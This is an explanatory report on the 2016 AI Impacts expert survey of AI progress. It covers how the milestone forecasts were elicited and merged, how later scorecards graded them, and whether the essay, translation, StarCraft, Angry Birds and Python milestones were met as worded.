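# Did AI researchers underestimate progress? The 2016 survey milestones and how they were scored

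## What did the 2016 survey ask, and what did researchers forecast?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a survey of machine learning researchers about the future of their field. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of human-level AI, first ran it in May and June 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. The survey included broad questions about when machines might do everything people can, as well as 32 narrow tasks, which the team called milestones. These included writing a history essay good enough for high marks at school, folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, beating the best players of the video game StarCraft II, and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

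Respondents expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. Those ten years have now passed, and people have argued about the forecasts for much of that time. Some writers hold that AI managed these tasks well before researchers expected, and that researchers are therefore too slow to see progress coming. Others reply that AI has not managed several of the tasks at all, as the survey worded them. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and people often quote a forecast without saying which survey it comes from, which adds to the confusion. But even the 2016 answers alone support several different accounts of what researchers forecast.

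### Who answered

The team wrote to all 1,634 authors who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, replied. The team left the survey's topic out of the invitation to avoid drawing only people with strong views. According to AI Impacts' copy of the questionnaire, *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the survey was expected to take a median of 12 minutes, and the team paid $250 to every tenth person who finished.

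The 352 volunteers were a roughly fair sample. Compared with a random sample of people who didn't respond, they had fewer citations (about 2,700 on average, compared with 4,500) and had started their doctorates more recently (8.6 years earlier, compared with 11.1). Grace and colleagues considered these differences small. They also acknowledged that the two conferences represent machine learning, not AI as a whole. This matters a little here because the milestones involving laundry, Lego and a five-kilometre race for a two-legged robot are robotics problems.

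A bigger limit is that few people considered any one task. Each respondent saw a random four of the 32 milestones. The milestone with the most answers, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, got 52, while StarCraft got 24. The team also split respondents between two ways of asking the question, so each version got even fewer answers.

### What "feasible" means

Respondents forecast when each task would become feasible, not when somebody would do it. The survey defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could implement the task in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to".

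This makes some sense, because a researcher may know a lot about what the technology can do and little about whether Google will ever work on Angry Birds. But it makes the forecasts hard to check. If nobody has built a system that does the task, the forecast may still have been right, because perhaps no rich lab tried. If somebody has built one, the task was already feasible some time earlier, when less than a year of work remained. If scorers use the date of the first public demonstration, they will therefore put the milestone somewhat too late and make researchers who underestimated progress look better than they should. Scorers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and mark a milestone as met without any demonstration, because they feel sure that a leading lab could have done the task by now.

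Some members of the original team came to think this was a problem. In a follow-up survey in late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues dropped "feasible" and asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", to make it easier to tell whether a forecast had come true (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). This is a stricter standard, since a task has to be feasible before anyone can achieve it. Even so, the new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys included. That suggests researchers had begun to find the 2016 dates too late, although whether the shift was statistically significant depended on the statistical test used. The comparison is also imperfect because some milestones were reworded. For example, the school essay in the 2016 survey became a ten-page college essay in 2019.

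### Two ways of asking

About half of the respondents got a fixed-probability question: in how many years will the task have a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of being feasible? The other half got a fixed-years question: how likely is the task to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? (The methods section of the paper gives the middle date as 25 years, but the questionnaire has 20.)

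AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the project's own write-up, noted that respondents consistently gave later forecasts when asked for a probability than when asked for a year. The gap appeared for most of the tasks, for the questions about human-level AI, and in pilot tests before the survey. A perfectly consistent forecaster would treat the two types of question as equivalent, because both ask for three points on the same probability curve, which starts near zero today and rises over time.

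One milestone, for example, was for AI to produce a high-school history essay good enough to earn top marks and get past plagiarism detectors. Twenty people answered the fixed-probability question about it. Their median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance (2018), 7 years for a 50% chance (2023) and 15 years for a 90% chance (2031). Twenty-two people answered the fixed-years question, and their median answers were a 25% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Although both groups were drawn at random from the same researchers, the median forecast was a 90% chance by 2031 in the first group and a 50% chance by 2036 in the second.

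Respondents also disagreed within each group. In the breakdown by Zhang and colleagues, the fixed-probability group's estimates of the time until a 50% chance of the essay milestone ranged from 1 to 20 years. In the fixed-years group, one respondent gave the essay no chance within ten years and another gave it 90%.

### How the paper got a single date

Grace and colleagues had no evidence that either form of question leads to better forecasts, so they averaged over both in three steps.

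1. For each respondent, take the three answers as three points and fit a smooth rising curve to them. The team used the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale, and picked the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the three points.
2. Average everyone's curves, year by year. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability on person i's curve that the task is feasible t years after the survey, then the group's curve is F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.
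3. Find the year in which the group's curve crosses 50%, that is, the t for which F(t) = 0.5.

The "median" reported in the paper is the halfway point of an averaged curve, so it may not match the middle respondent's answer or anyone else's.

For the essay, the combined curve crosses 50% at 9.6 years, or early 2026. Three quarters of the fixed-probability group put a 50% chance at ten years or sooner, so their curves are mostly well above 50% by then. The fixed-years group gave ten years a mean probability of 36% (higher than the median of 25% because a few people were very confident). Averaging the two groups gives a probability near 50% at about ten years.

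The survey's most widely repeated date is 2026. In the abstract, Grace and colleagues wrote that researchers predict AI "will outperform humans" in activities such as "writing high-school essays (by 2026)", and *Viewpoint*, the journal version of the paper, contains the same sentence. It greatly simplifies the responses. Respondents gave even odds that by 2026 a top lab could build such a system within a year if it wanted to, and the task was to get high grades, not to outperform human pupils.

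Suppose an AI that could write the essay arrived in 2023. That would match the fixed-probability median exactly, but it would be three years earlier than the paper's merged date and thirteen years earlier than the fixed-years answers, which reach 50% only in 2036. All three dates come from the same survey, so a writer could make researchers look accurate or badly wrong by choosing which one to use.

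Of the three dates, the merged one best represents the whole group because it is the only one that uses everyone's answers, but it depends on how those answers are merged. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 data, they preferred a different method, partly because it is less sensitive to outliers. It still fits a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then draws a single curve from the median shape and the median scale. For the essay milestone, this moves the date of an even chance only from 2026 to 2025. For the milestone about writing simple Python code, it moves the date from late 2024 to 2031, using answers from the same 36 people.

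Under the original method, the group's combined forecast puts the chance of AI writing the essay at 25% by 2020 and 75% by 2038. Under the newer method, those dates are 2022 and 2029. An AI that could write the essay in 2023 would fall within both ranges, so it would be somewhat early but not very surprising given the group's forecast.

### The five disputed milestones

Most of the later arguments concern five milestones: the essay, the Python code, translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, beating the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, and beating the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The table gives the median answers that AI Impacts published for each form of the question, and the merged dates from the list of milestones at the end of the paper. Calendar years count from the end of May 2016, the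 middle of the survey.

| Milestone | People who answered | Fixed-probability medians: years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-years median: chance within 10 years | Merged date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school essay | 42 | 2, 7, 15 | 25% | 9.6 years (2026) |
| Translation | 42 | 3, 7, 15 | 50% | 8 years (2024) |
| StarCraft II | 24 | 2, 5, 10 | 70% | 6 years (2022) |
| Angry Birds | 39 | 2, 4, 6 | 90% | 3 years (2019) |
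| Simple Python code | 36 | 3, 10, 20 | 50% | 8.2 years (2024) |

When asked how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability, researchers gave both essay writing and translation an even chance in about seven years. When asked for the probability within a fixed number of years, they rated translation twice as likely as the essay within the decade. Whether researchers in 2016 thought of essay writing as a distant prospect therefore depends on which question is used.

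The Angry Birds row is odd in a different way. Its merged date, 3 years, is earlier than the fixed-probability median of 4, although fixed-years questions are expected to push forecasts later. The curve fitting probably explains this. The fixed-years group wasn't asked about any date before year ten. The typical member gave a 90% chance by year ten, and a fitted gamma curve supplied the probabilities for earlier years. The simplest gamma curve, an exponential, reaches 50% at about year three if it reaches 90% at year ten. The 2019 forecast therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve, not just on what respondents believed about 2019.

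StarCraft has the least evidence of the five milestones, with only twelve people answering each form of the question. In the fixed-years form, their probabilities for ten years ranged from 5% to 100%. The two published summaries give different medians for these answers, 70% in AI Impacts and 55% in Zhang and colleagues. With so few people, a handful of different answers could have moved the forecast by years, so it would be unwise to base any claim about the field's foresight on this row alone.

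Grace and colleagues treated the reliability of their respondents' forecasts as an open question. They cited a long-running study of political forecasting by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But they also cited the steady pace of progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, and the well-established gains in accuracy from pooling many people's guesses. They offered the milestones as a test, since respondents expected many of them within a decade, "providing ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts".

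This was optimistic for individuals, since each respondent saw only four milestones, far too few to separate a good forecaster from a lucky one. The group's forecasts are easier to test because they give a probability for each of 32 tasks. We can check whether the tasks researchers thought likely happened more often than those they thought unlikely, and whether more or fewer tasks had happened by a given year than they forecast.

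## Did the scorecards find that researchers underestimated progress?

The first attempt to check a milestone suggested that they did. One of the 32 milestones was to outperform professional game testers at all Atari games, without game-specific knowledge. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In spring 2020, DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline at all 57 Atari games in a common benchmark. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, judged it "more likely than not" that the milestone was already feasible.

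The difficulty was the word "all", since there are hundreds of Atari games. But the benchmark's designers had picked 50 of them more or less at random from a longer list. Grace reasoned that a program good at those would probably be good at the others too, or that a rich lab could get it there within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires. Grace also noted that only 19 people had answered one form of the question and 20 the other, and advised waiting for more results before concluding much from this one.

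Two people graded the whole list in 2023, and both marked the Atari milestone as unmet, probably because they used a different test. Patrick Levermore counted a milestone only if a lab had achieved it and said so publicly, and nobody had shown an AI playing every Atari game. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the task as beating "the best human Atari players", which is harder than beating the benchmark's professional testers, who had about two hours to practise each game. Depending on the test, Agent57 either met the milestone six years before the median date or didn't meet it at all.

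### Levermore's scorecard

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. The researchers' forecasts implied about nine. (To get the expected number, add up the probabilities, so that two milestones with a 50% chance count as one.)

Levermore assumed that a task becomes feasible about a year before somebody demonstrates it. The scorecard therefore compares what AI had publicly done 6.5 years after the survey with researchers' forecasts for 5.5 years after it. It uses only the fixed-probability answers, because the earliest date in the fixed-years question was 2026.

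To measure accuracy, Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Respondents gave dates for only three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), so the survey doesn't directly give a probability for 5.5 years. Levermore rounded down to the highest of the three reached by then, or used 10% if none had been. The table shows how this works for two milestones, and how the results change if you draw a straight line between the medians instead.

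| Milestone | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Levermore's verdict | Rounded forecast and score | Straight-line forecast and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 3, 10, 20 | Met | 10%: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | 24%: 0.57 |
| Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | Unmet | 50%: (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | 80%: 0.64 |

Levermore thought that rounding down was unfair to the researchers. It was unfair for Python, but it favored them for Angry Birds. Using six years instead of 5.5 would have raised the Angry Birds forecast to 90% and its score to 0.81. These effects nearly cancel out over all 32 milestones. The Brier score is 0.21 with rounding and 0.22 with straight lines.

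The first version of the scorecard, which is still online, gives a score of 0.19. Two days later, Levermore changed two verdicts, which raised the score to 0.21. StarCraft went from met to unmet, and explaining a machine's moves in a computer game went from unmet to met. The whole increase came from the second change, where the rounded forecast was 10%, because StarCraft's 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Accepting Grace's verdict on Atari would raise the score to 0.24. Levermore was also unsure how many milestones had been met, and gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. If the number were 15, researchers would look clearly too pessimistic.

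To test whether researchers generally expected progress too early or too late, Levermore shifted all their dates and scored them again. The score would have been 0.26 if every milestone had been forecast to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times sooner. Shifts of 1.2 times gave 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for sooner ones. (Applying the rounding rule to the published medians gives 0.24 and 0.25 for the 1.5-times shifts, which are smaller penalties in the same direction.) This is decent evidence that researchers had the overall pace about right.

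The researchers' score of 0.21 is much weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Choosing 31% requires knowing the final total, but using the researchers' own total of nine, or 28% each, gives 0.22. Levermore found that shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave a worse score, 0.31, but that was a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

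The individual verdicts show that researchers didn't do better because they underestimated progress in some areas and overestimated it in others by about as much. They gave eight milestones at least an even chance of happening within 5.5 years, and four of those didn't happen: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. They gave the other 24 less than an even chance, and six of those did happen: writing Python code, transcribing speech, filming a scene from a new angle, explaining game moves, and two kinds of question answering. Levermore said AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

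### Alexander's two tables

Later in 2023, Alexander reached a similar verdict in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judging the 2016 forecasts "just right". Alexander used the same fixed-probability medians and agreed with Levermore's corrected verdicts on everything except the essay, which Alexander counted as met in 2023, so this second verdict isn't independent confirmation.

By Alexander's count, researchers gave six dates that were too early and six that were too late. The late ones are the six surprises listed above. The early ones are for milestones that AI had still not met when their dates came: StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, 20-minute Atari, phone banking and translation. But Alexander's table has three more that AI met six months to a year after the forecast date: sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar images and answering factual questions. With those included, nine dates were too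 early, six were too late and two were right, so if anything researchers were slightly too optimistic. Of the eleven milestones with median dates up to 2023, five had happened, close to the half you'd expect from even odds.

Alexander was most impressed by the forecast for the essay milestone, which "this panel of 352 experts" had correctly dated to 2023. But that date leaves out everyone who was asked the fixed-years question, and Grace and colleagues published a merged date of 2026.

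Alexander then graded the 2022 survey and found very different results, with nine milestones coming earlier than the median forecast and none later. For eight of the nine, researchers had given less than a 10% chance of the milestone coming so soon. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 researchers responded between June and August of that year. Almost all the questions were the same as in 2016, but only about 45 of the respondents had taken part in the first survey.

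| Milestone | When AI met it, according to Alexander | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar images | 2021 | mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Simple Python code | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Explain game moves | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| High-school essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Angry Birds | Not by 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |

The "none later" result is uninformative because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 no milestone could yet have arrived later than its median forecast. The early arrivals are harder to dismiss. If researchers' 10% dates were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived before them, but eight did. Alexander may have undercounted, because the 2022 table marks speech transcription and the new-angle video as unmet, while the 2016 table marks both as met by 2022.

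AI had met three of the nine milestones before the survey went out. A poker program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't include something that had already happened, and so imagined a harder task. Alexander answers this objection by pointing to ChatGPT, which came out a few months after the survey closed. His judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which researchers had put between four and ten years away. This is a good answer if the verdicts are right, but a stricter reader might reject some of them.

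### Why did the second group do so much worse?

Alexander suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. Platt's Law, an old joke, holds that forecasts always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Alexander suggested that respondents do something similar with smaller tasks, choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but possible problem. Respondents who always chose six years would say 2022 in a 2016 survey and 2028 in a 2022 survey. If AI then achieved the task in 2023, the 2016 group would look more accurate, even though neither group knew anything about the date.

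We can test whether researchers had a stable view of when AI would achieve each task by looking at how far their predicted dates moved. With a stable view, the dates should have stayed the same. If researchers only had a sense of how many years away each task was, the dates should have moved later by the six years between the surveys. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

Many of the medians are also round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 of them were exactly five years away. Respondents seem to have relied on stock answers, but the most common one halved in six years. They had noticed that AI was getting closer to these tasks but underestimated how close it was.

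Some of the shift was also justified. By the summer of 2022, the dates forecast in 2016 for StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry had passed without AI succeeding at them, so anyone who still thought those tasks were unsolved had to choose a later date. Poker is better evidence for Alexander's explanation, because its forecast date moved eight years later even though AI had met the milestone on time.

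### Where the claim of underestimation comes from

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a widely read review of AI forecasts by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes that AI researchers' estimates have "historically" been "too pessimistic". As evidence, it reports that researchers in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but a year later moved that date to 2025 and most of their other dates earlier too. This evidence doesn't include the 2016 milestones.

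Alexander's table gives the 2022 survey's Python date as 2025, while 80,000 Hours gives it as "around 2027". Both may be correct summaries of the survey. Alexander used medians, while 80,000 Hours used a chart from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that merges both forms of the question. The chart shows each date as a dot without a number, so 80,000 Hours probably estimated the date by eye. Merging should usually make dates later, because fixed-years answers run later, but it made the 2016 Python date earlier, so it may not fully explain the difference. Both dates are too late if, as Alexander judged, AI could write the code by 2021.

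The 2016 survey's dates for Python were also too late by that standard, so 80,000 Hours could have used that survey to make the same point. But Python is one of the tasks where AI most exceeded expectations. Someone who chose the laundry task instead could argue just as easily that researchers are too optimistic.

The other part of the argument, that forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, is correct. In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, 2,778 researchers took the survey. They gave earlier dates than the 2022 group for 21 of the 32 milestones, and the average change was one year. Their date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The changes for individual milestones were less clear, and only seven of the 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level among people who got the fixed-probability question.

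This suggests that researchers came to see the 2022 forecasts as too late. It doesn't show the same about the 2016 forecasts, most of which were earlier. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks across the two surveys and found that 15 had moved later by 2022. When ChatGPT arrived, the 2016 forecasts for these tasks were often closer to the truth than those made in the summer of 2022.

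Misreading the 2016 survey's questions can also make researchers seem to have underestimated progress. One milestone was for AI to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as the best human players have played, and the median forecast was late 2024. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol two months before the survey began, but by the survey's estimate it had played about a hundred million games and Lee about 50,000. Respondents were forecasting when AI could win with roughly 2,000 times less practice than AlphaGo, so it would be wrong to report that they expected AI to take another decade to win at Go.

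Benjamin Todd made the broadest recent claim of underestimation in October 2026, when he reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

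Todd's title refers to forecasts much newer than the 2016 survey. Many come from a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025, and the most striking one comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. That is strong evidence that researchers' December 2024 forecasts for mathematics were far too slow, but the 2016 survey didn't include that milestone, which was only added in 2023.

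## Were the essay, translation, StarCraft, Angry Birds and Python milestones met as worded?

On a loose reading, AI has met the essay, translation and Python milestones, but it hadn't met the other two disputed milestones, StarCraft and Angry Birds, when Levermore and Alexander graded the list in 2023. On a strict reading, StarCraft is more clearly unmet, and Python is left open because people disagree about what the Python milestone's wording allows.

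| Milestone | Conditions in the wording | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school essay | High grades in a history class; passes plagiarism detectors | Met in 2023 | Probably met in 2023, if "plagiarism detector" means a tool that looks for copied text |
| Translation | As good as a fluent bilingual person with no translation skill; most types of text; most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic | Met by about 2024 | Probably met by 2025, with Arabic the least certain |
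| StarCraft II | Beats the best players at least half the time; given a video of the screen | Close in 2019, but not met by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| Angry Birds | Beats the best players on new levels | Not met by 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| Simple Python code | Concise, efficient, readable code for algorithms like quicksort; given only a specification and examples | Met in 2021 | Depends on whether "given only" limits the training data |

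### The history essay

The milestone required an essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". AI Impacts' sample question was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution.

In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI couldn't yet do this, reasoning that if a school essay written entirely by ChatGPT had earned high marks, somebody would have said so publicly. The reported marks were poor. One high-school teacher gave two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower, and a university essay on social policy, assembled from ChatGPT's better paragraphs, passed with a mark of 53. A reader of the scorecard then tried the whaling question, telling ChatGPT to write as the highest-scoring student in the class. A history teacher gave the result 5 out of 9, which is a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16 but not a high grade.

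These few essays came from the first version of ChatGPT and took little work, whereas the survey asked what a top lab could do with up to a year of effort. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Levermore had not looked into it in depth but thought that it met the milestone and that its abilities had probably been in place by February. Levermore also accepted a later argument that Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote well enough, but did not change the published verdict because Bing had come too late for the scorecard. By then the two graders agreed about what AI could do and differed only over the cut-off date. The survey's definition of "feasible" favors Alexander's answer of 2023, or even a slightly earlier one.

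Both graders relied on their impressions of the essays, which is weaker evidence than having teachers mark AI essays and pupils' essays without knowing which is which. Blind marking would help establish when the milestone was met, but it is unlikely to change the overall verdict, given how much language models have improved since GPT-4.

How hard the plagiarism condition is to meet depends on what counts as a plagiarism detector. In 2016 the term meant software that compares an essay with existing texts and flags matching passages. A language model usually writes new sentences, so its essays easily pass that kind of check. Schools began using tools meant to detect AI writing only after ChatGPT appeared, and an essay can fail one of those even if none of it is copied.

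The narrower meaning is the better one. Respondents could hardly have been forecasting whether AI would evade tools that schools didn't yet use, and the condition was obviously meant to stop a system from handing in somebody else's essay. Under the broader meaning, an AI could also meet the milestone one year and fail it the next because the detectors had improved.

### Translation

To meet the translation milestone, an AI only has to translate as well as someone who speaks both languages but has no skill at translating. However, it has to do so for most types of text and most popular languages, including ones known to be difficult.

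Both graders marked the translation milestone as unmet in 2023, on thin evidence. Alexander first counted it as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, then accepted Levermore's verdict, but was less sure of it than of any other. Levermore had asked three bilingual friends, one of whom had taken a university course in translation, and all three thought they translated web pages better than AI did. Levermore also noted that organizations still paid bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese, but conceded that businesses might just be slow to adopt the technology.

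The machine translation conference WMT holds a yearly contest that provides much better evidence. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest. Bilingual annotators marked the errors in each machine translation and, for most language pairs, scored it from 0 to 100. They did the same for translations that the organizers had commissioned from professional agencies. The organizers then used a statistical significance test to sort humans and machines into ranked groups.

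The professionals' translations reached the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. From English into the three languages named in the survey, they were in the third group for Czech, the second for Chinese and the first for Egyptian Arabic. So the best systems did better than professionals in Czech and Chinese, while the milestone only requires matching an amateur.

Arabic is less clear. No system did significantly better than the professionals, but we can't tell from that whether the systems were better or worse than an untrained bilingual person. Egyptian Arabic is also a dialect, quite different from the standard Arabic of most books and newspapers, and the survey's wording was just "Arabic". Japanese is similarly unclear, because the human translation was alone in the top group.

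The contest covered news, fiction, social media posts and speech, and the organizers deliberately picked difficult texts for all of these except fiction. For Chinese, the best system scored 98 on fiction, 92 on social media, 88 on news and 84 on speech, where errors in the automatic transcripts probably lowered its score. These genres cover "most types of text" well, although they leave out specialized fields such as law and medicine, where an untrained bilingual person would also struggle. The scores are less precise than they look, because a single annotator scored all the Czech translations and the Chinese annotators agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.23). Kocmi and colleagues also warn that counting errors may overrate translations of fiction that are correct but dull.

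The professionals also may not have done a very good job. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked at how human translations ranked in earlier WMT contests that used a more detailed error scheme. In 2022 and 2023, humans came first in five of six language pairs. The exception was Chinese to English in 2023, where they came 12th of 16. Annotators found errors in 87% of the human-translated passages, so the machines were beating a poor translation.

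In 2024, humans came first in none of the three language pairs, and this time poor human translation doesn't fully explain the result. The English–Spanish human translation had errors in only 19% of its passages, the lowest share of any human translation Kim and colleagues examined, but it still came 8th of 15. This is my main reason for dating the loose verdict to about 2024. AI may have passed the untrained bilingual person earlier, since professionals set a higher standard.

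AI still makes translation mistakes that no fluent person would. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for "nurse", although the nurses must be men. The benchmark has 3,456 such inputs in 109 languages. But contributors could add an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed it, and Zouhar and colleagues say the benchmark isn't meant to show how well AI translates typical text. An untrained bilingual person would also make many mistakes, though different ones.

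Nobody in these contests compared AI directly with untrained bilingual people, so the strict verdict remains "probably". The 2026 contest is unlikely to help. According to WMT (2026), any reference translations in it are machine translations that people corrected or an automatic process selected, so they can't serve as an independent human competitor.

### StarCraft

The AI has to beat the best human players of StarCraft II at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The main evidence is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that in 2019 ranked above 99.8% of human players.

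Levermore changed the StarCraft verdict from met to unmet after Alexander objected that AlphaStar hadn't beaten the champions. AlphaStar beat professionals more than half the time, which would meet the milestone if "the best human players" meant professionals in general, but Levermore decided that the phrase more likely means the very best. AlphaStar won about two thirds of its games against Serral, one of the strongest players in the world, but only when Serral played under heavy restrictions.

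The condition AlphaStar most clearly failed was playing from a video of the screen, but neither verdict depended on it. The game's software gave AlphaStar data about the units in play, so it never had to identify them from an image. Identifying objects on the screen was a real part of the problem in 2016. DeepMind had become famous for a program that learned Atari games from the picture alone, and many respondents would have understood "a video of the screen" to mean the same task in a much harder game.

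The best defense of the original verdict relies on the word "feasible". DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act, to stop it from winning through inhuman speed, but the milestone has no speed limit. One of Levermore's readers argued that AlphaStar without the limit could have beaten anyone, and that a lab could have trained an image-recognition system to turn the video into the data AlphaStar needed. Both steps sound like less than a year's work for DeepMind. Alexander considered this kind of argument too speculative, and had seen no further progress since 2019. I would also count the milestone as unmet, because strong players often find weaknesses in game-playing programs that nobody predicted, and the only way to know is to play the games. But it is a close call, and a grader who gives more weight to "feasible" could reasonably count the milestone as met.

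### Angry Birds

Angry Birds is the clearest case of researchers expecting too much. They gave AI a 90% chance of reaching this milestone by 2022, and Alexander found that it was the only one of the 32 not met by its 90% date. Respondents to the 2022 survey again expected AI to achieve it before any other task.

The Angry Birds milestone requires an AI to play new levels better than the best human players. AIBirds, a contest held at a major AI conference, has the same goal, and the survey cited it for context. The wording is clear enough that strict and loose readings give the same answer, and both graders marked the milestone as unmet in 2023.

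The Angry Birds milestone was probably hard largely because it required playing new levels. Programs had mastered Atari games by playing the same game over and over. On a new Angry Birds level, a program has to predict how a pile of blocks will fall without having practiced on that level. Respondents may have seen Angry Birds as a simple phone game and assumed that the Atari methods would soon handle it.

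The forecast could still have been right if no well-funded lab tried, and DeepMind would have gained far less attention from winning at Angry Birds than from winning at Go. But the same excuse could be made for almost any failed forecast about a task that nobody has much reason to automate, and it is a weak defence when the forecast gave a 90% chance. The 2023 verdicts came after the date by which that chance applied, so they are enough to judge the forecast, though they are little evidence of what AI could do at Angry Birds now.

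### Python

The full wording of this milestone is much narrower than "write simple Python code". The system has to write concise, efficient and readable code for simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. It is "given only" a specification that defines when a list is sorted, plus a few examples of quicksort at work.

Both graders counted this as met, and Alexander dated it to 2021, the year OpenAI released its coding model Codex. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts disagreed because OpenAI had trained Codex on public code, which contains many copies of quicksort, so the model had received far more than a specification and some examples. Levermore replied that "given" probably refers to what the system receives when someone sets it the task, after training, and that a limit on training would have been worded "trained only on".

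Other milestones on the list partly support Levermore, because the survey's designers usually mentioned training explicitly when they wanted to set rules about it. The Go milestone limits the AI to "training only on as many games" as the best players have played, and under another, the system "may train on other games".

But the sorting milestone, which comes just before the Python one in AI Impacts' list, suggests the opposite. It requires a system to learn to sort long lists "without being given the form of the solution", and its description mentions an earlier system that had learned to sort from records containing "a lot of information about the form of the solution". Here "given" plainly covers training data. The two milestones are so similar that the designers may well have wanted both to test whether a system can work out an algorithm from examples. A model that has read thousands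 of quicksort programs only has to recognize which algorithm the examples show, instead of working it out.

The respondents may not have read it that way. Each saw only four milestones, so most of those who answered the Python question never saw the sorting one.

In a 2025 online forum discussion, two users disagreed about whether ChatGPT met the Python milestone, even leaving aside the question of training. One, who had apparently taken the 2023 survey, described the properties of a sorted list, called it a "foobar", and asked ChatGPT for a program that would turn any list of numbers into one. ChatGPT wrote a sorting program. The user judged this a failure because the program had no lines to handle a one-item list or input that wasn't a list. The other user replied that the program already returned a one-item list unchanged, and that the request specified a list of numbers. This user thought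 most people who took the survey would accept the answer.

The second user was right about the code. The milestone requires concise code, and checks for a case the program already handles make it longer. The test is also closer to the survey's wording than most tests, since the request never named the algorithm. But it doesn't settle Stein-Perlman's objection. To do that, a lab would have to remove every sorting program from a model's training data and then see whether the model could write one from examples.

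### The case for and against strict readings

The main argument for reading the milestones strictly is that the wording was fixed in 2016, before anyone knew which tasks would turn out to be easy. Graders who work from a short label can change the task without noticing. Alexander's table lists "Beat the best human Starcraft players" with no mention of video, and leaves the grades and plagiarism detectors out of the essay milestone. Short labels can also make a milestone harder. The same table has AI folding laundry "as well as the best humans", when the survey asked only for the speed and quality of the median shop employee.

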